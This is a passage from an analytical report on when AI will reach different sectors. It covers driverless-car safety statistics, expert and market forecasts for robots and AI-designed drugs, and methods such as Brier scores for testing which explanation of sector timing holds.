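Human drivers would have about three deaths over 275 million miles, so if driverless cars had none, it would be unlikely to be luck. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, the total distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles if one death occurred, and about 580 million if two did.

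Waymo must have reached 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, because it drove 33.3 million in California alone between July and September. Strictly speaking, it hasn't passed the test, because one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such accidents. A driver in the Waymo could not reasonably have prevented this. But the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so leaving this death out would make the comparison unfair.

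The test has other flaws. The national rate covers motorcycles, lorries and country roads, while Waymo's cars mostly drive in cities. Waymo's total also combines the records of many software versions, so the good record of older versions could hide a rare and deadly fault in a new one.

### Injuries as a proxy for deaths

Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can get an answer sooner by using them as a proxy, and Kalra and Paddock's figures show how much sooner.

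| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single one to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20 per cent lower, if it really is | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row describes a test that allows for some failures and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, the imaginary fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to complete it.

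Injuries can be a misleading proxy, like tumour shrinkage in a drug trial. A car could avoid most minor collisions and still make rare, terrible mistakes. The Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian while it was pulling over, which is normally sensible after a collision. Millions of miles of ordinary driving might never have revealed that fault.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records from the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million driverless miles. Its percentages imply about 183 crashes with an injury,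 where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues worked with Waymo, so an independent check is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent *more* in Austin, where there were few crashes.

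Neither comparison shows that the cars would be safer everywhere. Waymo's cars drive only on roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human figures on Waymo's site leave out freeways and come from five cities that don't get much snow. The figures also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating the average is easier than beating a careful driver. But some of Waymo's remaining crashes are hard for any driver to avoid. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

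Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because US law requires them to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that different companies report, but this can't show how often their cars crash.

### Failing a test is quicker than passing one

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed only 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. Rejecting a system that crashes this often takes far fewer than 275 million miles of driving.

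This difference helps explain the long gap between the first demonstrations and the first service. Early on, cars made so many mistakes that engineers could find and fix new ones every day. As the cars improved, mistakes became rarer, and engineers had to drive further to find each one. If a car makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day will make it ten times a day. If the mistake happens once in ten million miles, the same fleet will make it about once in three years. Simulation helps, but mainly with situations engineers have already thought of.

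Waymo opened to the public in one city after about 20 million miles of road tests and a great deal of simulation, then expanded as its record improved. Slow verification didn't force it to wait for 275 million miles first. Kalra and Paddock had recommended something similar, with pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Public use then sped up verification. At its recent pace in California alone, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about two years.

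### Remote staff, maps, money and neighbours

The three rival views leave out much of what has slowed driverless taxis since 2020. Brooks thinks the most important number is how often the cars need human help, because paying helpers reduces the savings from not paying drivers. Remote workers advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

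Brooks writes that the cars are believed to need remote advice every few miles. In the California data, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help between July and September, or only about one every 200 miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a car can ask for advice without stopping. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time, 26 full-time workers could handle all the stops from more than four million rides.

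The bigger problem, which that average doesn't show, is that many cars can need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights. But the cars had sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to cross, and these had arrived faster than staff could answer them. The company promised software that would let the cars handle more situations without human help. Brooks worries about what would happen in an earthquake, when the phone network might fail too.

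Mapping also takes work, since Waymo has to prepare each area before it opens there. This work seems to be getting faster. In July 2026 Waymo was about to start driving without a human in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and it opened to the public there less than two months later. In October it added nearly 250 square miles to five existing service areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

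The cars are expensive because of their sensors. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, a fleet of 3,600 would cost $360 million, which Google's parent company can easily afford. A million would cost $100 billion, and Waymo's annualized revenue was only about $350 million in late 2025. Demand may also limit the fleet in some places. Between July and September 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than the number of customers, or that Waymo was using some cars to prepare for new areas.

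Local opposition matters most where it can change the law. San Francisco officials objected to the expansion of paid driverless taxis in 2023, but the state had the power to decide and approved the expansion. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because the plan lacked support. Traffic jams like the one Brooks describes in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 could make such plans harder to pass elsewhere.

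### Different explanations fit different stages

Before about 2017, nobody had a car good enough to carry the public without a driver, so early permission couldn't have brought a service. The verification argument best explains the last and slowest part of development, when the remaining mistakes were rare and each one took a long time to find. The data-supply view explains some of the earlier progress in recognising objects, but not why the company with the most miles fell behind.

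Once Waymo and Cruise were ready, some of their opening dates depended on getting permission, especially in California, and accidents could lead to that permission being withdrawn. Since then, roll-out has been the main limit. But Waymo's cars have not become ready for all conditions at once. They were ready for the streets of Phoenix in 2020, but after several safety incidents, Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 for more than two months. Denver's winter will test whether the cars are ready for regular snow.

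Other robots won't necessarily take as long. When a factory robot drops a metal bracket, it usually wastes only a few seconds, and its owner can fence it off from people, so it can be much less reliable than a car. Its makers can also learn from common mistakes instead of waiting for rare ones. But driving is easier in one way, because a car has only three main controls (steering, power and braking) and its job is to avoid touching things. A humanoid has around 80 joints and has to handle objects, and both data and good simulators for that are scarce. The data-supply view is therefore likely to explain more about robot hands than it did about cars.

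The closest comparison to driverless cars is humanoid robots in homes, which could fall on a child or drop a pan of boiling water. If a regulator wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, the maker would need about three million hours without such an injury. Ten robots working eight hours a day would take about a century to reach that total. A thousand would take about a year, but a thousand families would be living with the robots before the evidence was complete.

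## What dates and orders have forecasters given?

Forecasters have given dates for many events in robotics and medicine, but rarely the same ones. A company could sell the first useful household robot decades before robots do a tenth of the world's manual work, so two forecasters can give very different dates without disagreeing.

The largest regular set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, instead projects current trends forward. The website Metaculus combines volunteers' probabilities for events, as in its question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …*. Banks and market researchers forecast sales. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's figures for humanoid robots, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid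 Robots* (2025) gives a much lower estimate.

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a short sequence of dates in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or probability | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | AI outperforms people at driving a truck, working in retail and working as a surgeon | 50% by 2027, 2031 and 2053 | Respondents' judgement |
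| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Late 2023 | AI can physically wire a new home | 50% by about 2040 | Respondents' judgement |
| RoboticsTomorrow | April 2025 | Companies ship just over 40,000 humanoids in a year | 2032 | Market model with slow uptake |
| Altman | June 2025 | Agents do real cognitive work; AI finds new insights; robots do tasks in the real world | 2025; probably 2026; possibly 2027 | Recent progress |
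| LEAP experts | 2025 | Driverless cars make 20% of US ride-hailing trips | End of 2030 | Panellists' judgement |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI-discovered drugs make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs | 2040 | Panellists' judgement |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | AI's contributions lead to an approved drug | Unlikely by 2030 | Length of trials and current regulation |
| Bank of America, in Fortune | March 2026 | Companies ship 1.2 million humanoids in a year | 2030 | Falling cost |
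| Metaculus | 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video sells for under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | Falling prices and progress in learning from video |

None of these forecasters dated chip design separately, though it is the sector where AI has got furthest.

### How the LEAP panel works

LEAP began in June 2025 and should run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier tournaments, also take part. Some of the superforecasters earned their records in a contest run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

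The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panellists for numbers and written explanations. It words most questions so that it can check the answers later, and reports the median, or middle, answer for each group. Not every panellist answers every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The experts' answers differed little by profession, and economists, for example, were no more sceptical than computer scientists.

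LEAP's forecast for driverless taxis is one of its clearest, because it specifies a level of use. Driverless cars made 0.27 per cent of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. By the end of 2030, the median expert expected 20 per cent, the median member of the public 12 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The growth that each forecast needs over those six years is easy to work out:

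**yearly growth factor = (final share ÷ starting share)^(1/6)**

For the experts' forecast to come true, the national share has to grow by about 105 per cent a year, which is slightly more than doubling. The superforecasters' forecast requires growth of about 76 per cent a year. Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, which is close to the experts' rate, but driverless rides in California grew by only 50 per cent. If the national share grew by 50 per cent a year for six years, it would reach about 3 per cent. National growth is probably faster than California's, because California is one of Waymo's older markets.

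Even if driverless cars provide 20 per cent of US ride-hailing in 2030, as the experts forecast, they would account for only a small share of the miles driven in the country, because most people drive their own cars.

### The question about "rapid" progress

The institute first reported that the average expert in the LEAP survey saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

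The two can have very different answers. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, the panellist expects 85 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 20 per cent will choose it anyway. The panellist should then answer:

**(0.20 × 85%) + (0.80 × 20%) = 33%**

So somebody who thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance could correctly answer the survey with 33 per cent. One superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and some other panellists probably did too, so nobody can be sure what the 23 per cent represents.

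The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, and comments on its *Introducing LEAP* record the same correction there. The institute defended asking experts to forecast the panel's verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and such a forecast can at least be scored. It also said that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but thought the survey should also have asked for each expert's own probability.

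Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also thought LEAP's "slow" scenario was too optimistic about robots to count as slow, because it has household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this with two other forecasts. Metaculus's median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst expected a humanoid for household chores around 2035. The comparison is a little unfair, because LEAP's slow-scenario robot works slowly, needs occasional human guidance and can handle only some modern homes, which is much easier to achieve than a reliable, general robot.

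*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses similar scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they can do dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be in use yet.

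Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4 per cent on average. Karger and colleagues told people to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall, so an economist could choose the moderate one because of office work while expecting robots to lag. The 61.4 per cent therefore can't be read as the chance they saw of robotaxis that can drive anywhere. Because the scenarios tie the sectors together, they show little about which sector people expect AI to reach first.

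### Robots on sale, in use and replacing workers

Bank of America's forecast for annual humanoid shipments in 2030 is 30 times RoboticsTomorrow's forecast for 2032. The bank expected 90,000 shipments in 2026 alone, more than twice that 2032 figure.

The bank bases its argument on cost. It estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Cheaper parts matter much more if price is what stops companies from buying the robots than if the robots can't do the work. Denain and Rivière's higher production estimates for 2030 assume that humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual jobs. Without that change, manufacturers would have to find many buyers for less capable machines to sell 1.2 million.

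Analysts have trouble forecasting humanoid robot numbers even for the current year. Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 Chinese humanoids, doubled it and then raised it again by June, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports. Sales of ordinary industrial robots are easier to predict because companies already buy about 500,000 a year. Deloitte expects AI and labour shortages to push annual sales above a million by 2030, according to Robotics 24/7's *Deloitte*.

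The Metaculus question about a $20,000 robot sets a fairly low standard, since some humanoids already cost less than that. The robot must also be general-purpose and able to learn new tasks from video. Forecasters gave uncertainty about how to judge this as one reason for a higher probability. A robot could meet the standard without many people buying it.

Replacing workers is a much harder test. In Metaculus's *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Nathan Metzger writes that several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent, general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another forecaster, Yann Riviere, points out that replacing seven million workers would take a great many robots. Both could be right, because even three million new humanoids a year, all sent to the United States and each replacing one worker, would take more than two years to replace seven million people. Robots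 that worked day and night could each replace more than one worker, which would shorten that time.

Forecasters also expect robots to reach some workplaces before others. LatestLY's *Next 5 Years Will Shape Robotics Future* (2026) summarises four World Economic Forum scenarios for 2031. In one of the two that the Forum considers most likely, robots spread steadily through ports, warehouses and mines. In the other, robots disappoint investors and retreat to a few industrial uses. The Forum describes a future in which robots also help in healthcare and construction as desirable but distant. It bases this order on how predictable the surroundings are and how much the public trusts robots there, but gives no probabilities, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

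### AI-designed drugs and longer lives

Epoch AI expected AI to make steady progress by 2030 in all four fields it studied: software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. It projected that, if trends in test scores continue, AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn a sketch of a proof into a formal one, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. But it thought physical research tasks would advance proportionally less than digital ones, partly because software and mathematics have fewer experiments to wait for, a reason close to the verification argument.

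Epoch AI's forecast for drugs also depends on how long trials take. Any drug approved by 2030 was already in development in 2025, so Epoch AI thought AI's contributions were unlikely to lead to an approved product by then. But companies had already used AI on some of those drugs, including lirafugratinib. On a loose definition of AI's contribution, the forecast failed within about a year, when lirafugratinib was approved in September 2026. The forecast could still turn out right for drugs where AI both chose the target and designed the molecule, because none of them is close to approval.

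LEAP's forecast for 2040 has the same problem of definition, and its panellists disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs, and another quarter expected 10 per cent or less. The median forecast was 15 per cent among the public and 45 per cent among superforecasters.

The forecast is about sales, so one very successful drug could decide it. If new drugs sold $20 billion in a year and one AI-discovered drug made up $5 billion of that, the experts' 25 per cent would come true even if AI had contributed nothing to the others. The date is also closer than it seems, because a new drug takes 12 to 16 years to go from the start of research to approval. Unless trials get much faster, most drugs approved in 2040 would come from research begun between 2024 and 2028.

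More approved drugs wouldn't necessarily mean much better health. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a panel's forecasts, made in June and July 2026, of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and patients are poor. None of the three rival views covers the roll-out of treatments.

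The same panel expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. This is far slower than the change Amodei hopes for, in which many decades of progress in biology happen in five or ten years, though discoveries take time to affect life expectancy.

### Do forecasters agree on the order?

Most recent forecasters expect AI to reach digital work first. Epoch AI, Erdil and Altman all say so explicitly. Altman expects agents first, then new insights, then robots. Forecasters disagree much more about dates. Altman thought robots might be doing real-world tasks by 2027, while Brooks expected it to take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to become profitable.

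Some of that gap comes from how loosely Altman described the event. Humanoids were moving brackets in Mercedes-Benz factories in 2026, so someone could argue that the robots he predicted came early. Brooks was asking for a machine dexterous enough to earn money, and a successful pilot doesn't prove that a robot can do that. Altman's essay also gives no separate reason for the order, so it doesn't support any of the rival views.

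Forecasters haven't always expected AI to do digital work first. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected AI to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031, but not to write a bestselling book until 2049. In 2024, Erdil listed novel-writing among the jobs AI would automate early.

The researchers surveyed in late 2023 also got one order wrong. They thought AI would be able to wire a new home around 2040 and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2050. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, while people still wire new homes. The verification argument implies this order, because a computer can check a formal proof but an inspector has to visit a house to check its wiring. But the data-supply view implies it too, since mathematicians have published far more than electricians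 have recorded about what their hands do.

It is less clear whether robots or medicine comes first. On a strict reading, Epoch AI's forecast puts the first AI-designed drug after 2030, and Metaculus forecasters expect a cheap general-purpose robot to be on sale by then. The order could easily reverse for wider use, since AI-discovered drugs could make up a quarter of new sales by 2040 while robots still do only a small share of manual work.

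On the LEAP panel, superforecasters expected less than half as much from driverless cars as the experts did, but almost twice as much from AI-discovered drugs. Drug discovery was the only subject on which they were more optimistic than the experts. The two forecasts cover different years and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two fields.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these differences. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations are made of tasks. A difference of five years between two sectors could easily come from the wording of the questions.

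### What changed in 2026

The surveys of AI researchers, Altman's sequence, Epoch AI's report and LEAP's forecasts for taxis and drugs all predate the advances of 2026. Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without human help as a task where AI wasn't yet showing much progress.

LEAP has measured how its panel's views changed, though not sector by sector. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's overall impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11 per cent lowered it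 by more than one point, while most changed it by one point or less.

Panellists also forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

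These updates are more informative about office work than about robots. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical tasks, and the median expert's date for it was 2050. If the obstacle for humanoids is too little data on touch or a shortage of gears, a panellist could move that date ten years earlier without changing their humanoid forecast.

Surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the shift as consistent. However, in its first example, a survey published in 2016, respondents already gave human-level AI about a 50 per cent chance by mid-century. That is close to the 2047 date that Grace and colleagues found in 2023. The shift is clearer within Grace and colleagues' own surveys, where the date for AI doing every task moved from about 2060 in the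 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains a failed forecast. The team had expected investment in humanoid robots to fade, but reports that it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The team had doubted that companies would find profitable uses for the robots, and still thinks that doubt may prove right. But it had wrongly assumed that investors would wait to see whether companies found such uses.

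Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that his own forecasts of March 2025 were too slow, as were those of most experts. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that whatever they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Applying the same correction to Altman's forecast for robots would extend it from about two years to between two and six, giving a date between 2027 and 2031. But Todd was reviewing AI progress in general, and nobody knows whether the correction works for physical machines, which have to be built.

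## How can forecasts of sector timing be tested against each other?

A forecaster can get a date right for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks a lack of data is holding back household robots and someone who blames regulation might both expect them in 2035. If the robots arrive that year, both will look right. Scoring dates shows who forecasts well, but to find out which explanation is correct, researchers need tests for which the explanations predict different results.

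### Scoring single forecasts

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

**Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The table shows scores for two invented forecasters on three events, with invented outcomes.

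| Event, by the end of 2028 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells a chip that an AI agent designed from a short specification | 80% | 60% | Happens | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Driverless cars make 10% of US ride-hailing trips | 40% | 20% | Doesn't happen | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| The FDA approves a drug for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule | 10% | 30% | Doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.09 |
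| **Average** | | | | **0.07** | **0.10** |

A does better, but if the chip had gone on sale a month too late, A would have scored 0.27 and B 0.16. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

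Nobody can score a forecast of "50 per cent by 2035" until the event happens or 2035 ends. Asking for probabilities by several dates, as LEAP often does, is better because the forecasts for earlier dates can be scored sooner. Most of the results available today are still for short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests forecasting ability and scores it on a scale where coin-flip guessing gets 50 per cent and perfect foresight gets 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have been settled, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

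People who forecast the next few months well may not be good at forecasting the next ten years. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the link between short-range and medium-range accuracy as an open question that its 2030 questions should help answer once they are settled. Until then, a good short-range record is only weak evidence that someone can forecast when AI will reach a sector.

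### Comparing the order

A forecaster may be more confident about the order of sectors than about any date. AI could reach three sectors in six different orders, so a random guess at the order has a one in six chance of being right.

The verification argument tends to put hardware first, robotics second and medicine last, because engineers can simulate much of a chip, while drug trials take years. The regulatory-calendar view gives the same order, because the rules are loosest for chip design and strictest for medicines. The data-supply view may put robotics last, because hospitals have large archives of scans and records, but hardly anyone has recorded how people use their hands.

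If AI reaches hardware first, then robotics, then medicine, that will count against the data-supply view but leave the other two views tied. It won't count heavily, because the data-supply view would still have put two of the three pairs of sectors in the right order, compared with an average of one and a half for a random guess.

The order also depends on which products and levels of use a forecaster chooses. AI software for reading scans was on sale long before humanoids started work in factories, so a forecaster could put medicine before robotics. But driverless taxis were carrying the public in 2020, and regulators still haven't approved a drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule, so a forecaster could also put robotics first.

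Testing forecasts on more sectors makes a lucky guess less likely, since AI could reach five sectors in 120 different orders. But outcomes in different sectors are linked, so adding sectors helps less than it would if they were independent. Suppose one new model speeds up chip design, drug discovery and laboratory robots in the same year. If a forecaster got all three right by anticipating that model, this should count as one good prediction.

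### Cases where the views disagree

An event's outcome can favour one view over another only if the event is more likely under one than the other. Suppose supporters of the data-supply view give a general household robot a 20 per cent chance of selling 100,000 units by 2032, while supporters of the regulatory-calendar view give it 70 per cent because few rules restrict it. If the robot sells that many, the outcome was 3.5 times as likely under the regulatory-calendar view (70 ÷ 20). If it doesn't, the outcome was about 2.7 times as likely under the data-supply view (80 ÷ 30).

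The table shows how far each of eight uses of AI had progressed. It doesn't give arrival dates because no single level of use would suit all eight as a definition of arrival.

| Use of AI | Time to check | Usable data | Permission in the US | Position by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | About a day, even for a huge proof | Little in formal code, plenty in ordinary papers | None | Has solved famous open problems | Counts somewhat against data supply |
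| Chip logic | Seconds to days | Mostly company secrets | None | Helped to design an advanced chip | Counts against data supply |
| Walking robots | Seconds in simulation | Little at first | Few special rules | Four-legged robots sell in the tens of thousands | Counts against data supply |
| General household robots | Seconds for one action, years for rare injuries | Very little | Safety rules, usually no prior approval | Not in ordinary use | Counts against regulation |
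| Prescription renewals | Minutes for a doctor's opinion | Plenty | A licence or special exemption | A pilot in Utah | Favours regulation |
| Eye screening for diabetes | Minutes for a specialist's opinion | Large archives | Authorised since 2018 | About 0.09% of patients by 2023 | Counts against all three |
| Weather forecasting | Days, or minutes against past records | Decades of measurements | None | In routine use | Fits all three |
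| New drugs | Years | Little on how patients respond | Approval after trials | No approved drug with both target and molecule from AI | Fits all three |

In formal mathematics, people or AI systems write proofs in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Writing these proofs by hand is slow. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes volunteers formalising the prime number theorem in a few spare hours at weekends. By contrast, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

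AI became very good at formal proofs even though people had written few of them, as the verification argument predicts. Supporters of the data-supply view can reply that AI models were trained on an enormous amount of ordinary mathematics, so chip logic and walking robots are slightly better cases against their view.

Weather forecasting can't help decide between those two views, because the same archive provides both the training data and the quick checks. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of past weather and tested it on later years, so researchers didn't have to wait for new weather. Forecasters also don't need a licence for each new model, so all three views predict early use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model routinely in February 2025.

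The verification argument is especially hard to separate from the regulatory-calendar view, because governments often regulate work where mistakes are dangerous and slow to appear. Prescription renewals help separate them because they are quick to check but legally restricted. Work that takes decades to check but has few rules, such as choosing which trees to plant for timber, would also help. If AI became good at this work early, that would count against the verification argument. Wide use alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because landowners might adopt cheap advice without knowing whether it was right.

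### Changing one factor at a time

Even when forecasts make clearly different predictions about a case, the result can have other explanations. Mathematics, for example, differs from household robotics in many ways besides checking, data and regulation. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons in which one factor changes and everything else stays much the same.

Xiaomi and AgiBot have already tested the effect of data by training versions of the same model on different amounts of it. Their experiments show that data limits what robots can do, but they don't show how soon people will use robots. A large public collection of touch recordings would provide a broader test. If a lack of touch data is the main obstacle, many companies' robots should soon improve at the tasks in the collection and improve much less at other tasks.

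For medicine, the change could be a new proxy measure. In April 2024 an FDA advisory committee voted 12 to 0 in favour of using one in trials of drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers look for traces of cancer that remain after treatment, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. If slow checking is what delays drugs, new myeloma drugs should start to reach patients sooner than drugs for similar cancers without such a proxy.

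When a regulator accepts a proxy measurement, it changes both how quickly a company can check a drug and what the law requires. Companies can start using the measurement before then to decide which drugs to develop. If development sped up when they started using it, faster checking would be the likely reason. If it sped up only after the regulator accepted the proxy, the change in legal requirements probably mattered more.

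A change in the law gives the clearest result if it comes as a surprise. When companies know about a change years ahead, they can have products ready when it takes effect, and sales will jump even if they could have been ready much sooner. Utah's prescribing pilots could be a partial test. If the state made its exemptions permanent and use stayed low, as it did for eye screening, that would point to an obstacle other than the law.

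### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

Another way to test the views is to compare how fast AI improves at different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, does this with nine benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's method assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. On its own software tasks, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed at about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and 14 per cent of eight-hour ones.

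METR used published scores rather than running new experiments. It combined them with estimates of how long the tasks take people, and calculated the horizon that best fitted each model's results. METR had only an overall score for some benchmarks, so it assumed that difficulty rose with task length as it does on METR's own tasks. This assumption can produce large errors. METR used a separate method for Tesla's driving system.

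| Work | Time horizon in 2025 | Time for progress to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

A measure that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only about 2.3-fold. Computer use was far behind, but it was not improving more slowly. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months each.

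Tesla has progressed slowly despite its huge supply of driving data, which again fits the verification argument better than the data-supply view. But this is weak evidence because it comes from one company's system, measured by a different method.

METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. Its comparison therefore provides little evidence about work that is hard to check, a weakness it shares with Wei's evidence for the verification argument. METR also thinks researchers may tend to create benchmarks for fields where AI is about to improve. The skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid US occupations, are mostly missing from the benchmarks.

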